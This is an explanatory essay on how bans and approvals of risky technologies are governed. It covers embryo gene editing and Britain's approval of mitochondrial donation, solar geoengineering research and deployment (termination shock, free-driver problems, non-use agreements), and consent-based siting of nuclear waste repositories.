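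The June paper reported no large deletions at PCSK9 in 124 samples from 40 embryos. If the samples were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. But cells from the same embryo are not independent, and counting embryos instead raises the limit to about 7%. *Nature* published the study that September, and Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that large deletions did occur, though much less often than with CRISPR. In some experiments, editing before the first division reached every cell. But the changes elsewhere were too unpredictable, and Egli concluded that clinical use would not be safe. An official ruling on safety in June would have had more favourable evidence than one ruling in September.

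The researchers followed the embryos for only six or seven days. Longer experiments might reveal more, but researchers can learn how an edit affects health over a lifetime only by studying people born with it. They therefore can't gather some of the evidence for lifting a ban until it has been lifted.

Few couples now need editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. The exceptions are couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. A 2019 analysis of 19 diseases, cited by Undark, estimated that such couples would account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The science academies' 2020 report suggested that there could be up to 200 such couples in India for beta-thalassaemia and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle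 cell disease. Waiting therefore does little harm in the United States but could do more in poorer countries, where these diseases are more common. It would do far more harm if editing could prevent common illnesses such as heart disease, which some researchers predict but nobody has shown.

Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, thinks editing embryos to prevent disease is unnecessary because screening works, and that the June paper will mainly encourage designer babies. *China Science Daily* (中国科学报, 2026) reports his view and that of Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who fears that rich people will try embryo editing themselves. Greely estimates that setting up a suitable laboratory would cost perhaps a few million dollars. Egli replies that careful research discourages misuse by revealing the risks.

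### Companies that want the rules to change

Preventive has raised $30 million to study how to create edited babies safely, with the stated goal of preventing disease, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was working towards a first edited baby and might go to a country where this is legal. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, Preventive denied this and said it was doing only pre-clinical research.

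The entrepreneur Cathy Tie co-founded a similar company, Manhattan Genomics, in 2025. She told NPR (2025) that it wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, in New York. Its stated purpose is "responsible germline gene correction" for severe inherited diseases with well-understood mutations. It promises to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, and to move forward "only when safety thresholds are met". For now it only researches how to make edits more accurate and reduce mosaicism. It intends to offer mitochondrial donation if new federal or state legislation permits it. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, September 2026) reports the company's view that it may be time to reconsider the ban.

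Origin Genomics thus accepts the idea of waiting until conditions are met. But its launch statement gives no figures for the safety thresholds and does not specify who would confirm that the company had met them. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* argues that pursuing embryo editing for profit poses serious risks and that public debates with Tie lend her credibility.

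Some entrepreneurs want to edit embryos for reasons other than preventing disease. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that editing has hardly any medical benefit over screening, and that people want taller or smarter babies. Urnov agrees with him about screening but draws the opposite conclusion. A ban that lapsed once editing was safe, with no limits on what editing could be used for, would leave the market to settle their disagreement.

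### How Britain lifted a ban

Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have 37 genes, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe disease and early death. Mitochondrial donation combines the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. In pronuclear transfer, the version used in Newcastle, embryologists fertilise the mother's egg and the donor's egg, remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg, and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA.

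British law banned clinics from implanting an embryo with altered DNA. In 2008 Parliament allowed ministers to make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, by regulations that both Houses had to approve. Parliament therefore decided who could lift the ban, and for what purpose, years before anyone knew whether the technique would be good enough.

The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, asked an expert panel to review the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time the panel found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, but listed further experiments it wanted. In 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, concluded that families could ethically use the technique if research showed it was acceptably safe and effective.

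The regulator also ran workshops, public meetings and a survey, and reported general support in 2013. When the government consulted on draft regulations the next year, most respondents were opposed. The government went ahead, arguing that a consultation is not a vote because respondents are self-selected. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords voted 280 to 48 against an attempt to block them.

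After Parliament decided that the practice was acceptable, the regulator still had to decide whether the evidence was good enough to begin treatment, and for whom. The expert panel reviewed the evidence a fourth time in 2016 and recommended cautious use, only for women whom embryo testing was unlikely to help. The regulator licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017 and must still approve each patient.

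The Newcastle team published its first clinical results in July 2025. Of 22 women who had pronuclear transfer, eight became pregnant (36%). Seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and the eighth was still pregnant. The programme offered embryo testing to women for whom it was likely to work, and 16 of 39 became pregnant (41%). All eight babies born after pronuclear transfer were healthy at birth and were developing normally, although one later needed treatment for a heart rhythm problem and another had seizures that stopped by themselves. The mothers' faulty mitochondrial DNA ranged from undetectable to 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood. Symptoms usually appear at much higher levels, often put at around 80%.

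Eight children are too few to reveal a rare harm, and they are too young to reveal one that appears later in life. In a Greek trial of a similar technique for infertility, published in 2023, the share of mitochondrial DNA from the mother rose in one of six children from under 1% in the embryo to between 30% and 60% at birth. The mothers in that trial had no mitochondrial disease, so the rise was harmless, but it could be serious in a family with the disease. The Newcastle doctors plan to follow the eight children until they are five, if their parents agree.

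Mitochondrial replacement differs from embryo editing in several ways that made it easier to approve. Embryologists replace whole mitochondria with working ones from a healthy woman and do not rewrite any genes. The technique involves 37 genes out of more than 20,000 and is of little use to anyone who wants a taller or cleverer child. Any mistake is also easier to keep from spreading to later generations, because males do not pass on their mitochondria. An American expert panel therefore recommended in 2016 that clinics implant only male embryos at first. Britain did not impose this limit. Its government also denied that the technique was "genetic modification", a term it reserved for changes to nuclear DNA, and critics found that definition convenient. The British case is therefore good evidence that careful steps can work, but weak evidence that embryo editing would be safe or acceptable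 to the public.

### Why moratoria fail

Nobody was responsible for enforcing the 2015 statement. Several American scientists learned something of He Jiankui's plans before he announced the births, but none made them public. No organization was set up to receive such a warning, and it was unclear which authority could have acted on one. Nobody was responsible for enforcing the Asilomar recommendations at first either, but research funders soon took on that role. A company with private investors does not need those funders' money, so they could not enforce rules on it in the same way.

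The 2015 organisers also didn't name anyone to judge whether the conditions had been met, so He Jiankui could judge that for himself. An honest applicant with excellent data, meanwhile, would find no one with the authority to accept it. The de facto moratorium on geoengineering likewise names no one to judge whether its conditions have been met.

A national ban can also move the work abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, used mitochondrial donation to help a Jordanian couple have a boy. He had the embryo transferred in Mexico, where the American rider did not apply. The FDA later told him to stop marketing the technique. Because parents can bring home a child born abroad, one permissive country can weaken every other country's ban. The bans still have some use, since each obstacle adds cost and delay and may deter an ordinary clinic.

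The American rider shows the opposite failure, a ban that continues by habit. It requires no scientific review and states no conditions for ending. In 2019 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives dropped it, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation, so American women who might benefit have to wait regardless of the British results. Yearly renewal does not ensure a review, because Congress can renew a paragraph in a large spending bill without looking at the evidence.

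### Writing the conditions for ending a ban

The British case suggests that different bodies should judge the two conditions set in 2015. A scientific panel with no stake in the answer would judge whether an edit is safe, and an elected parliament would vote on whether society should allow it. Without such a vote, people can only estimate for themselves whether there is "broad societal consensus". A 2025 call to halt the development of superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions and also does not say who decides whether they have been met.

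The safety condition needs a numerical limit. To be 95% confident that fewer than one edited embryo in a thousand had a large deletion, a panel would need about 3,000 edited embryos with no large deletions. That is far more than any laboratory has edited, and people who think embryo research is wrong would object to the attempt. A limit of one in a hundred would take about 300. To set a limit, a panel has to state how much risk it is willing to accept, which it can avoid doing if it only says "when it is safe". People can then also check whether anyone can meet the condition. If nobody can, the ban is permanent in practice, and its supporters should defend it as a permanent ban.

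Research must continue during the ban for any such condition to be met. In another embryo study, *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (*Nature*, June 2026), scientists used the method only to learn what one gene does in early development. A ban that stopped this kind of work would make its own conditions harder to meet. But the same research improves the tools available to someone who means to break the ban, so laboratories and licensing bodies should be required to tell a named authority about any attempts.

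Governments should lift a ban for one use at a time. Britain allowed one technique for one group of diseases, at one clinic at first, and a similar rule for editing might start with permits for couples who cannot otherwise have an unaffected child. Those permits should lapse if the clinic stops reporting on the children or if editing errors exceed a stated limit. Ending them would protect later families but could not undo the edits already made, so the first permits should be few.

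The law also has to specify what happens if the review date passes without a decision. Opponents of the ban have a reason to delay the review if the ban would then lapse, and supporters have one if it would continue. For a change that descendants may inherit, continuing the ban is the safer default, provided that the panel must publish its findings by a fixed date and parliament must then vote on them. Families who are waiting would at least know when to expect an answer.

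## Deciding on research and use when every country is affected: solar geoengineering

Britain could decide by itself to allow mitochondrial donation, because the treatment affects only the families who choose it and their descendants. No country could use solar geoengineering without affecting others, because particles released into the stratosphere over one country spread around the world. Cooling the planet this way would change the weather for billions of people who did not choose it. Governments have to decide whether to allow research and whether anyone may use the results, and much of the dispute is about how far the decision on research determines the decision on use.

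### How particles in the stratosphere cool the planet

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release particles, or a gas that turns into them, about 20 kilometres up. The particles would reflect a small share of sunlight back into space before it could warm the ground. Most computer simulations model the release of sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms droplets of sulphuric acid.

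Volcanoes also cool the Earth by releasing sulphur dioxide. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 17 million tonnes of it and cooled the Earth by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half, according to *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. Keeping the planet 1°C cooler would take the equivalent of roughly one such eruption every year.

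Solar geoengineering could start to lower temperatures within months (Lazard 2026, *Planetary Power*), but it would not restore the earlier climate. Rainfall would probably decrease overall, and models disagree about which regions would become wetter or drier. The oceans would continue to acidify because the carbon dioxide would remain in the atmosphere. The Royal Society (2025) says the technique can mask warming but not fix it.

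The particles stay up for only one to three years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so someone would have to keep replacing the particles. Erbach reports that even with ambitious emissions cuts, this would go on for around a century, until people had removed enough carbon dioxide to do without it. If emissions cuts fell short, it would have to continue indefinitely. At least three generations after the one that started the flights would have to continue them.

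### Termination shock

If the flights stopped suddenly, the warming they had masked would follow quickly. In *The Geoengineering Put*, the economists Hartzmark and Shue (2026) call this masked warming "ecological debt". They estimate that without any particles, carbon dioxide would cause warming of 2.3 × log₂(C/280) °C, where C is its concentration in parts per million and 280 is the pre-industrial level. At today's 427 parts per million, that is 1.4°C.

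Suppose governments use the particles to hold warming at 1.5°C, the warming the formula gives for about 440 parts per million, while emissions continue. At 595 parts per million, the planet would be 2.5°C warmer without the particles, so they would be hiding 1°C of warming. If the flights then stopped, Erbach's briefing implies that most of this warming would arrive over one to two decades. That is between 0.5°C and 1°C per decade, compared with about 0.35°C now. At 700 parts per million, the hidden warming would be about 1.5°C and the rise up to 1.5°C per decade. Farmers, cities and wild species would have to adapt to several decades' worth of change in one or two, and rainfall would probably also shift abruptly.

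The danger of stopping depends on how much warming the particles offset. Stopping a programme that offset only 0.2°C would add at most 0.2°C per decade. A mild version of this is already happening at sea. Sulphur pollution from ships used to brighten clouds and offset 3–5% of global warming, but cleaner fuels are now removing that cooling.

Some researchers think people exaggerate the risk. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a stop does serious harm only if it lasts. The particles take a year or more to fall, so operators would have months to resume flying before most of the warming arrived. If several countries kept spare aircraft, the loss of one base would not end the programme. Anyone who wanted to end it could do so slowly. Phasing out 1°C of cooling over 50 years would add only 0.2°C of warming per decade. The more warming the particles offset, the more reason governments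 would have to continue the programme or restart it, as Hartzmark and Shue also point out.

This answer works well for accidents if the spare aircraft already exist. Smith (2024) estimates that the first deployment would begin about two decades after a funded decision to go ahead, because nobody has built suitable aircraft. Rebuilding a lost fleet would be faster, but probably not fast enough. The answer works less well for political causes, such as a war between the operators or the discovery that the particles are ruining one region's harvests. Such a discovery would give people good reasons both for and against stopping quickly.

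Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5% chance each year that the programme ends for good, which gives a 39% chance over a century. To bring the chance over a century below 5%, the operators would have to reduce the yearly chance to about 0.05%, or one permanent failure in 2,000 years of operation. Nobody knows what the real figure would be, and few international arrangements have lasted even a century.

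### Harvard's balloon experiment

The best-known attempt to do research outdoors was the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. Harvard scientists planned to send a balloon up about 20 kilometres, release up to two kilograms of a material such as powdered chalk, and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and reacted. The sulphur dioxide released by Pinatubo weighed over eight billion times as much.

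The team arranged a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for 2021. It would have tested the balloon and instruments without releasing particles. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the Nordic countries and Russia, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking Harvard to cancel. They objected that the team had made an agreement with the Swedish Space Corporation without consulting the Saami, the Swedish government or the public, and that the project's advisory committee had no Swedish member. They also objected to the technology itself, which they thought could have catastrophic effects and would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

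The advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. Harvard ended the project in March 2024. The following month, Harvard Magazine (2024) quoted the researcher Wake Smith as saying that there had been no scientific field experiments on the method in the stratosphere. That year, local officials in Alameda, California, also stopped a test of marine cloud brightening, in which researchers spray sea salt to make low clouds more reflective.

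The balloon posed no physical danger to Kiruna. The Saami Council's main complaint was about authority, and it had a point, because the university whose scientists wanted to run the experiment had also set up the committee that oversaw it. But local consent suits a waste repository, where people nearby bear most of the risk, and is a poor test for a technology that affects everyone. People in Kiruna would be no more affected by the eventual use of solar geoengineering than people in Lagos or Dhaka, yet only those near the launch site had a practical way to say no.

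### Public money, private money and voluntary rules

Britain then became the largest public funder of research. In May 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced £56.8 million for 21 projects on whether cooling the climate could ever be feasible, safe and governable. Most involved modelling, laboratory work or monitoring, but five included plans for small outdoor experiments. ARIA required the teams to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor experiment. These rules respond to what went wrong in Sweden. However, ARIA wants the research done, and it also wrote the rules and decides whether each team has met them.

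Stardust Solutions, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, raised $60 million in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million. It is developing its own reflective particles, a system to release them and equipment to monitor them. Its staff have published some of their science. Three of them worked on *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), a laboratory study of how stratospheric gases interact with candidate particles, and disclosed their affiliation. Stardust published its guiding principles in April 2026.

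A company that publishes its research still has a conflict of interest. Stardust's investors could lose most of their money if the company found that the idea does not work, while a university team could report the same finding without that risk. In 2009 a group of academics proposed the Oxford Principles, which include regulating geoengineering as a public good and publishing results openly. A company with secret or patented particles fits these principles badly, since governments that came to depend on the particles would also depend on the company.

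The start-up Make Sunsets has acted without waiting for governments. It releases sulphur dioxide from balloons, in amounts too small to affect the climate, and sells "cooling credits" to customers. Its co-founder Luke Iseman said in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". Mexico announced a ban on experiments in 2023 after the company launched balloons there without authorisation.

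In February 2026 several organisations tried to fill the gap with a voluntary scheme, the Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform. The partners include the American Geophysical Union, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, India's Council on Energy, Environment and Water, and the US Natural Resources Defense Council (AGU, 2026). They planned a charter with "red lines", a public register of research plans and funding, independent scientific review, and rules on liability and intellectual property. Where research directly affects Indigenous or other communities, the guidance would include their free, prior and informed consent. ARIA said it would work towards becoming the first institution to adopt the rules.

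The platform neither authorises nor prohibits research. It may lead careful researchers to take more care and give funders a standard to require, but a company with private investors can ignore it. The 2015 statement on embryo editing had the same weakness, which made it easy for He Jiankui to get around.

### Does research weaken emissions cuts?

Many opponents fear that people will do less to cut emissions if they expect a cheap way to cool the planet. Researchers have tested parts of this moral hazard argument.

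In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo published the largest of these tests, an online experiment with 2,284 Americans. Some participants read about solar geoengineering, others about climate change in general and the rest about an unrelated topic. They could then donate money earned in the experiment to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. They also answered questions about a carbon tax and their own plans to cut emissions. The information about geoengineering made no detectable difference, and further statistical tests counted against a large effect. Erbach cites the study as evidence that such information did not change behaviour or policy preferences.

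An earlier German experiment found evidence against the moral hazard argument. Christine Merk and colleagues gave more than 650 people the chance to pay to offset emissions. Those who had read about stratospheric particles contributed more than those who had not, possibly because the idea alarmed them.

These experiments are reassuring about ordinary people who have read a short text, but they offer little evidence about the people whose decisions matter most. A finance minister under pressure to drop a carbon tax, or an oil company planning a field that will produce for 40 years, has far more to gain from believing that cooling will be available. Hartzmark and Shue model this incentive. In their main scenario, the prospect of geoengineering raises the present value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5% and lowers the best carbon tax by about 3.4%. Once the flights begin, geoengineering also reduces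 research on carbon removal until the concentration reaches 706 parts per million, after which the growing risk of a termination shock makes removal more valuable.

A 3.4% change is small, though it is much larger if people expect the flights to begin earlier. It also comes from a model of what a rational planner would do, so it is not evidence of what governments have done. Erbach finds no evidence that the prospect of geoengineering is behind the continuing rise in emissions, which began long before most politicians had heard of it. The risk is real but unproven, and it will grow if governments start to treat future cooling as part of their climate plans.

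### Is research already a commitment?

Another fear is that research will lead to use regardless of the results. Scientists build careers on the technology, investors want a return, and aircraft built for tests are available for deployment. The field is growing. The United Nations Environment Programme's issues note *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) reports that funding rose from about $35 million in 2010–2014 to over $110 million in 2020–2024. Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology, reports that funding nearly tripled in 2025. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberate intervention in the climate, which Heatmap covered in *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

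No study can yet test whether research on solar geoengineering leads to its use, because no research programme has reached the point where anyone could use its results. The record so far is mainly of cancelled experiments, and the field receives under 0.1% of all funding for climate research.

Nemet (2026), in *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, compared how much material proposed outdoor activities would release. Plans for early deployment would release about ten million times as much as the largest proposed experiments. Nemet thinks tests between these scales could teach scientists about the atmosphere and give governments practice at managing the technology while mistakes are still small. But the tests might also make deployment more likely regardless of their results.

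Tests also provide limited information. A release one-hundredth the size of Pinatubo's would be far larger than any proposed experiment, yet it would cool the Earth by only about 0.005°C if cooling scaled in proportion. Global temperature commonly varies by around 0.1°C from year to year, so nobody could detect the effect, let alone trace a failed monsoon to it. Researchers can use small tests to study how particles clump together or damage ozone, but not to learn what a full programme would do to rainfall in India. Erbach accepts that it may be impossible to assess all the risks before large-scale use.

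Research can therefore rule out a bad particle but cannot prove that deployment would be safe. Nemet proposes writing "exit ramps" in advance, meaning conditions under which a testing programme must not proceed. One such condition could require testing to stop if a plume destroyed more than a stated amount of ozone. It is hard to leave room for new knowledge without letting enthusiasts rewrite the conditions when a test goes badly. Someone who gains nothing from the next test should have the power to enforce them, for the same reason that a separate panel should judge when to lift a ban on embryo editing.

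Modelling and laboratory work are at most a weak commitment, because a government can stop paying for them and leave only knowledge behind. Building a fleet over Smith's two decades would involve billions of dollars, factories, trained crews and probably a few countries that had planned their future around the cooling. Research most plausibly turns into a commitment when a government decides to build the aircraft, years before the first large release. That decision would also be hard to hide, which gives other governments a chance to object.

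### Who has authority over use

No treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering. The nearest thing to a global rule is a non-binding 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the parties reaffirmed in November 2024. It is meant to apply until geoengineering has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been appropriately considered.

This decision, often called a moratorium, is not binding and has several loopholes. It addresses only governments that have joined the convention, which leaves out companies and the United States, one of the countries most able to act. It makes an exception for small-scale research in a "controlled setting", but people can disagree about whether an outdoor balloon experiment qualifies and how small the research must be. Another treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, bans changing the environment for military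 or other hostile purposes, but a government that wanted to cool the planet for everyone's good could claim that its purpose was peaceful.

Governments have twice failed to agree even to study geoengineering together. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries asked the United Nations Environment Assembly, which includes all UN members, to commission an assessment of geoengineering. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group to examine the benefits and risks of solar geoengineering alone. Kerry, Gupta and Hughes (2024) report that this proposal was also withdrawn for lack of consensus, after some countries in the Global South called for a non-use agreement. Some governments feared that an expert group would make the technology look acceptable.

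More than 600 academics support such an agreement. In the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), the campaign lists five commitments for governments:

- no public funding to develop the technology
- no outdoor experiments
- no patents
- no deployment, even of technology that others have developed
- no support for making it a policy option in international bodies.

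The campaigners do not want to ban climate or atmospheric science, but it would be hard to distinguish that science from development of the technology. A laboratory study of how chalk reacts with ozone could count as either.

Support for a non-use agreement is strongest in Africa. In July 2025, all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support at a conference of environment ministers, citing "significant and uncertain environmental, ethical, and geopolitical risks". Africa has done little to cause climate change and suffers badly from it, so its position shows that rich countries cannot assume those most at risk want the technology. But not all African scientists agree with their ministers, and some set up a research hub on climate intervention the same year.

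The European Parliament also opposes deployment. In October 2025 it called for a moratorium on use throughout the European Union, a global non-deployment agreement and better ways to detect secret use. It insisted that public money for research must not replace money for cutting emissions or adapting to climate change, but it did not call for an end to research. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, also called for a moratorium on deployment, though neither statement is a law.

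By May 2026, four US states had banned geoengineering experiments, starting with Tennessee in 2024, and 14 more were considering bans. Some supporters of these laws believe the conspiracy theory that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. A state can stop a balloon launch on its territory but can't keep out particles that drift in from elsewhere, so the laws restrict local research more than they protect residents from global use.

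In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a working paper on solar radiation modification (SRM). Its findings, reproduced in De Richter (2026), *UNEP: Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification*, begin with the conclusion that current science "does not support SRM as a viable climate response". The programme warned that models rely on idealised assumptions and that most research takes place in rich countries. But it left room for limited research under global oversight and wrote that "precaution does not mean paralysis". The non-use campaigners welcomed the conclusion about viability but objected to allowing more research, which they argued cannot solve what the programme itself had described as problems of justice and power.

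### The free-driver problem

Each country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with everyone, so each has a reason to free-ride by cutting too little. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that solar geoengineering could create the opposite problem, because one actor could afford it alone. Each country could add cooling but could not easily undo another's, so the actor that wants the most cooling, the "free driver", would set the temperature for all. According to Smith (2018), governments would then need to cooperate to restrain action instead of to increase it.

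A simple example shows why the other countries' preferences matter. Suppose three countries are equally important, and each one's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. The table shows the total loss in two cases.

| Cooling each country wants | No cooling | Free driver sets the level | All agree on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C, 0.5°C and 1.5°C | 2.5 | 3.25 | 1.17 |
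| 0.5°C, 1°C and 1.5°C | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

In the first case the free driver leaves the world worse off than if nobody had acted, but in the second the world is better off, because every country wanted some cooling. An agreement gives the best result in both cases. If no agreement is possible, the case for a ban depends heavily on how many countries would prefer no cooling at all, and nobody has reliable evidence on that number.

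Countries might also try to counteract the cooling, for instance by releasing gases that warm the planet. Economists writing for the London School of Economics used game theory to study what could happen if countries could either cool or warm the planet. The threat of counteraction could deter a free driver and encourage countries to negotiate, but it could also start a contest in which each side spends more and more to cancel the other's efforts. Disputes would be worse because it is difficult to prove what caused a particular drought, so a country could blame the flights for a failed harvest while the operators attributed it to chance.

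### Who could afford to act alone

Estimates of the cost vary widely. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) puts it at about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. A Goldman Sachs estimate from December 2026, reported by Eastmoney in *高盛测算：高空喷硫地球工程年耗至多700亿美元可降温1℃* (2026), is $60–70 billion. Stopping warming by cutting emissions would cost far more, roughly $1 trillion or more a year. But if Bangladesh, with an economy of around $450 billion, paid for one degree of cooling by itself, it would spend about 4% of its national income under the lower estimate and 14% under the higher one.

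Deployment faces obstacles besides money. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, considered a programme to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, which would need at least a hundred special aircraft. They think only ten states could build and run such a fleet. Other countries could stop most of those ten with sanctions or force. The paper concludes that only the United States and China could carry on against strong opposition. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, Harvard, November 2026) also concluded that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

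This makes a lone billionaire or desperate small country an unlikely free driver, but it does not make the outcome fair. The countries that most need cooling could not provide it, and the two that could impose it emit the most carbon dioxide. Kelkar (2026) reports in *Weather sovereignty* that the United States and China are beginning to treat changing the atmosphere as a matter of national security, which would make it harder for others to take part in the decision.

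India is an important case between these extremes. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* reports that the government's think tank, NITI Aayog, has set up a working group on the risks and governance of solar geoengineering, partly because of the country's dangerous heatwaves. Hartzmark and Shue argue that sanctions might not deter a government facing millions of deaths. Its threat to act alone could also push other countries to cooperate, which could give a poorer country influence even if it never deployed the technology.

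### Should governments rule out use?

Campaigners for non-use argue that no fair global decision is possible. A programme would need stable cooperation for a century or more among countries that cannot now agree to set up an expert group. Someone would have to choose a temperature for everyone, and people who lost their rain could not get compensation from any court or safely make the others stop. Consultation would not solve this, because people who can speak but cannot refuse have not consented. On this view, anyone who wants to develop the technology must show that it is safe and governable, which is nearly impossible given the limits of outdoor tests.

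Campaigners can also point to bans that have held. Governments have agreed not to mine in Antarctica and not to use biological or chemical weapons, and these agreements have not ended research in geology, biology or chemistry. Violations of a ban on large-scale deployment would be easier to detect than violations of these weapons bans, because a fleet of a hundred aircraft is much harder to conceal than a laboratory. Even if the United States and China refused to sign, other countries could deny them bases and make it politically harder for them to act alone.

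Those who favour research reply that refusing it is also a decision on behalf of people who cannot consent. Even if governments fully carried out the plans they had submitted by late 2025, the world would still warm by about 2.4°C. People who die in heatwaves or lose their homes to the sea did not agree to that either. If cooling could prevent some of this harm but nobody had studied it, they would suffer because of others' caution. Future generations would be in an even worse position. Wake Smith argues in his book, according to Mongabay's summary (2022), that people who may need to intervene later deserve to inherit research done now. Because the aircraft would take two decades to become available, a government that waited for an emergency would act too late or use something nobody had tested.

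Using a numerical model, Hartzmark and Shue find that geoengineering raises total welfare across a range of assumptions, even if stopping it would be permanent and do lasting damage to the economy. It can lower welfare if a stop is very likely and also causes large losses at moderate levels of carbon dioxide. But the model has a single planner who adds up everyone's welfare, so it leaves out the non-use campaigners' main objection, which is about who would lose and who would get to decide.

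The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The first is strongest against deployment, which almost no government supports today, and the second is strongest for research that harms nobody. The Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent group, accepts both and recommends research together with a moratorium on large-scale use. The remaining dispute is about outdoor tests and hardware. Banning tests that release a few kilograms of material would protect nobody from physical harm, and only those who ignored the ban would have the evidence. But permission for small tests should not extend to large ones. Governments could treat building a deployment fleet as a decision about use and refuse to fund or host one without a separate international agreement.

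It also matters who does the research. According to UNEP's 2025 note, institutions in high-income countries receive over 98% of the funding. The Degrees Initiative, which supports scientists in developing countries, has funded 39 projects in 23 countries with a little over $3 million in total, or about $80,000 each. Stardust alone has raised roughly 25 times that total. If rich countries justify research as a way to help the people whom warming harms most, those people need enough money to study how the particles would affect their own rainfall, and the freedom to conclude that nobody should release them.

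## Obtaining a host community's consent: where to bury nuclear waste

Unlike solar geoengineering, a deep geological repository occupies one place, so a government can ask the host community (the municipality or Indigenous nation where the repository would be built) for its consent and accept a refusal. Many governments adopted this approach only after trying others. In Sweden, residents of Kynnefjäll kept watch on a hill for 20 years from 1980 to keep drilling crews out.

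### The siting procedure

The organisation responsible for the waste starts by inviting communities to volunteer. The alternative is to find the best rock first and then approach the people who live there. Starting with geology favours later generations, who will depend on the rock to contain the waste. Starting with volunteers spares people from having to fight a plan they did not ask for, but it misses good sites where nobody volunteers and attracts places that badly need money.

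Geologists then screen the volunteers' land, either for the best site or for any site that meets a fixed standard. A search for the best site has no natural end, since opponents can always point to rock that nobody has drilled. With a fixed standard, the choice between acceptable sites can depend on how willing each community is. But the regulator has to set the standard before anyone volunteers, or it may be tempted to lower the standard for the only willing town.

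After passing the screening, communities study the project for several years and need funding for their own experts. The developer can provide the money quickly by paying directly, but it wants the community to agree. Swedish municipalities can instead draw on a national fund that the reactor owners pay into.

A community can withdraw during the study, and the main choice is when that right should end. An early deadline protects the developer, which may otherwise spend years drilling and then lose the site, but it makes the community decide without much of the safety evidence, which arrives only with the licence application. The developer can reduce its risk by keeping two candidates. If each has a 60% chance of agreeing, independently of the other, the chance that at least one agrees is 84%. A second candidate also makes it easier for the first to refuse.

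The community then makes a binding decision, by a council vote, a referendum or both. Councillors have more time to study the evidence, while a referendum is harder to dismiss as a deal between officials. The choice is hard to undo, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority. But a two-thirds rule would let just over a third of voters keep the waste in surface stores beside other towns, which never agreed to store it permanently.

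The law must also specify whether the government can override a refusal. An override may be necessary because the waste has to go somewhere and every town might refuse, but it may also give the developer less reason to earn a town's agreement.

National approval can come before or after the local vote. If parliament votes first, residents know the country is serious about the project, but refusing then means defying a national decision. If the town votes first, it is freer to say no.

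Finally, the nuclear regulator decides whether to license construction and, later, operation. It should ignore the project's popularity, since a town's consent does not affect how permeable the rock is. Designs can change during licensing, so the rules should specify which changes require asking residents for their consent again.

### Four countries

| Country | Local or state decision | National decision | Position now |
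|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Eurajoki council, January 2000: 20–7 for | Parliament, May 2001: 159–3 for | Repository built |
| Sweden | Östhammar council, October 2020: 38–7 for | Government approval, January 2022 | Under construction |
| Canada | Ignace residents' vote, April 2024: 77% of 640 for. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed in November 2024 | None yet | Federal assessment |
| United States | Nevada's governor objected, April 2002 | Congress overrode him: House 306–117; Senate 60–39 on taking up the measure | Abandoned |

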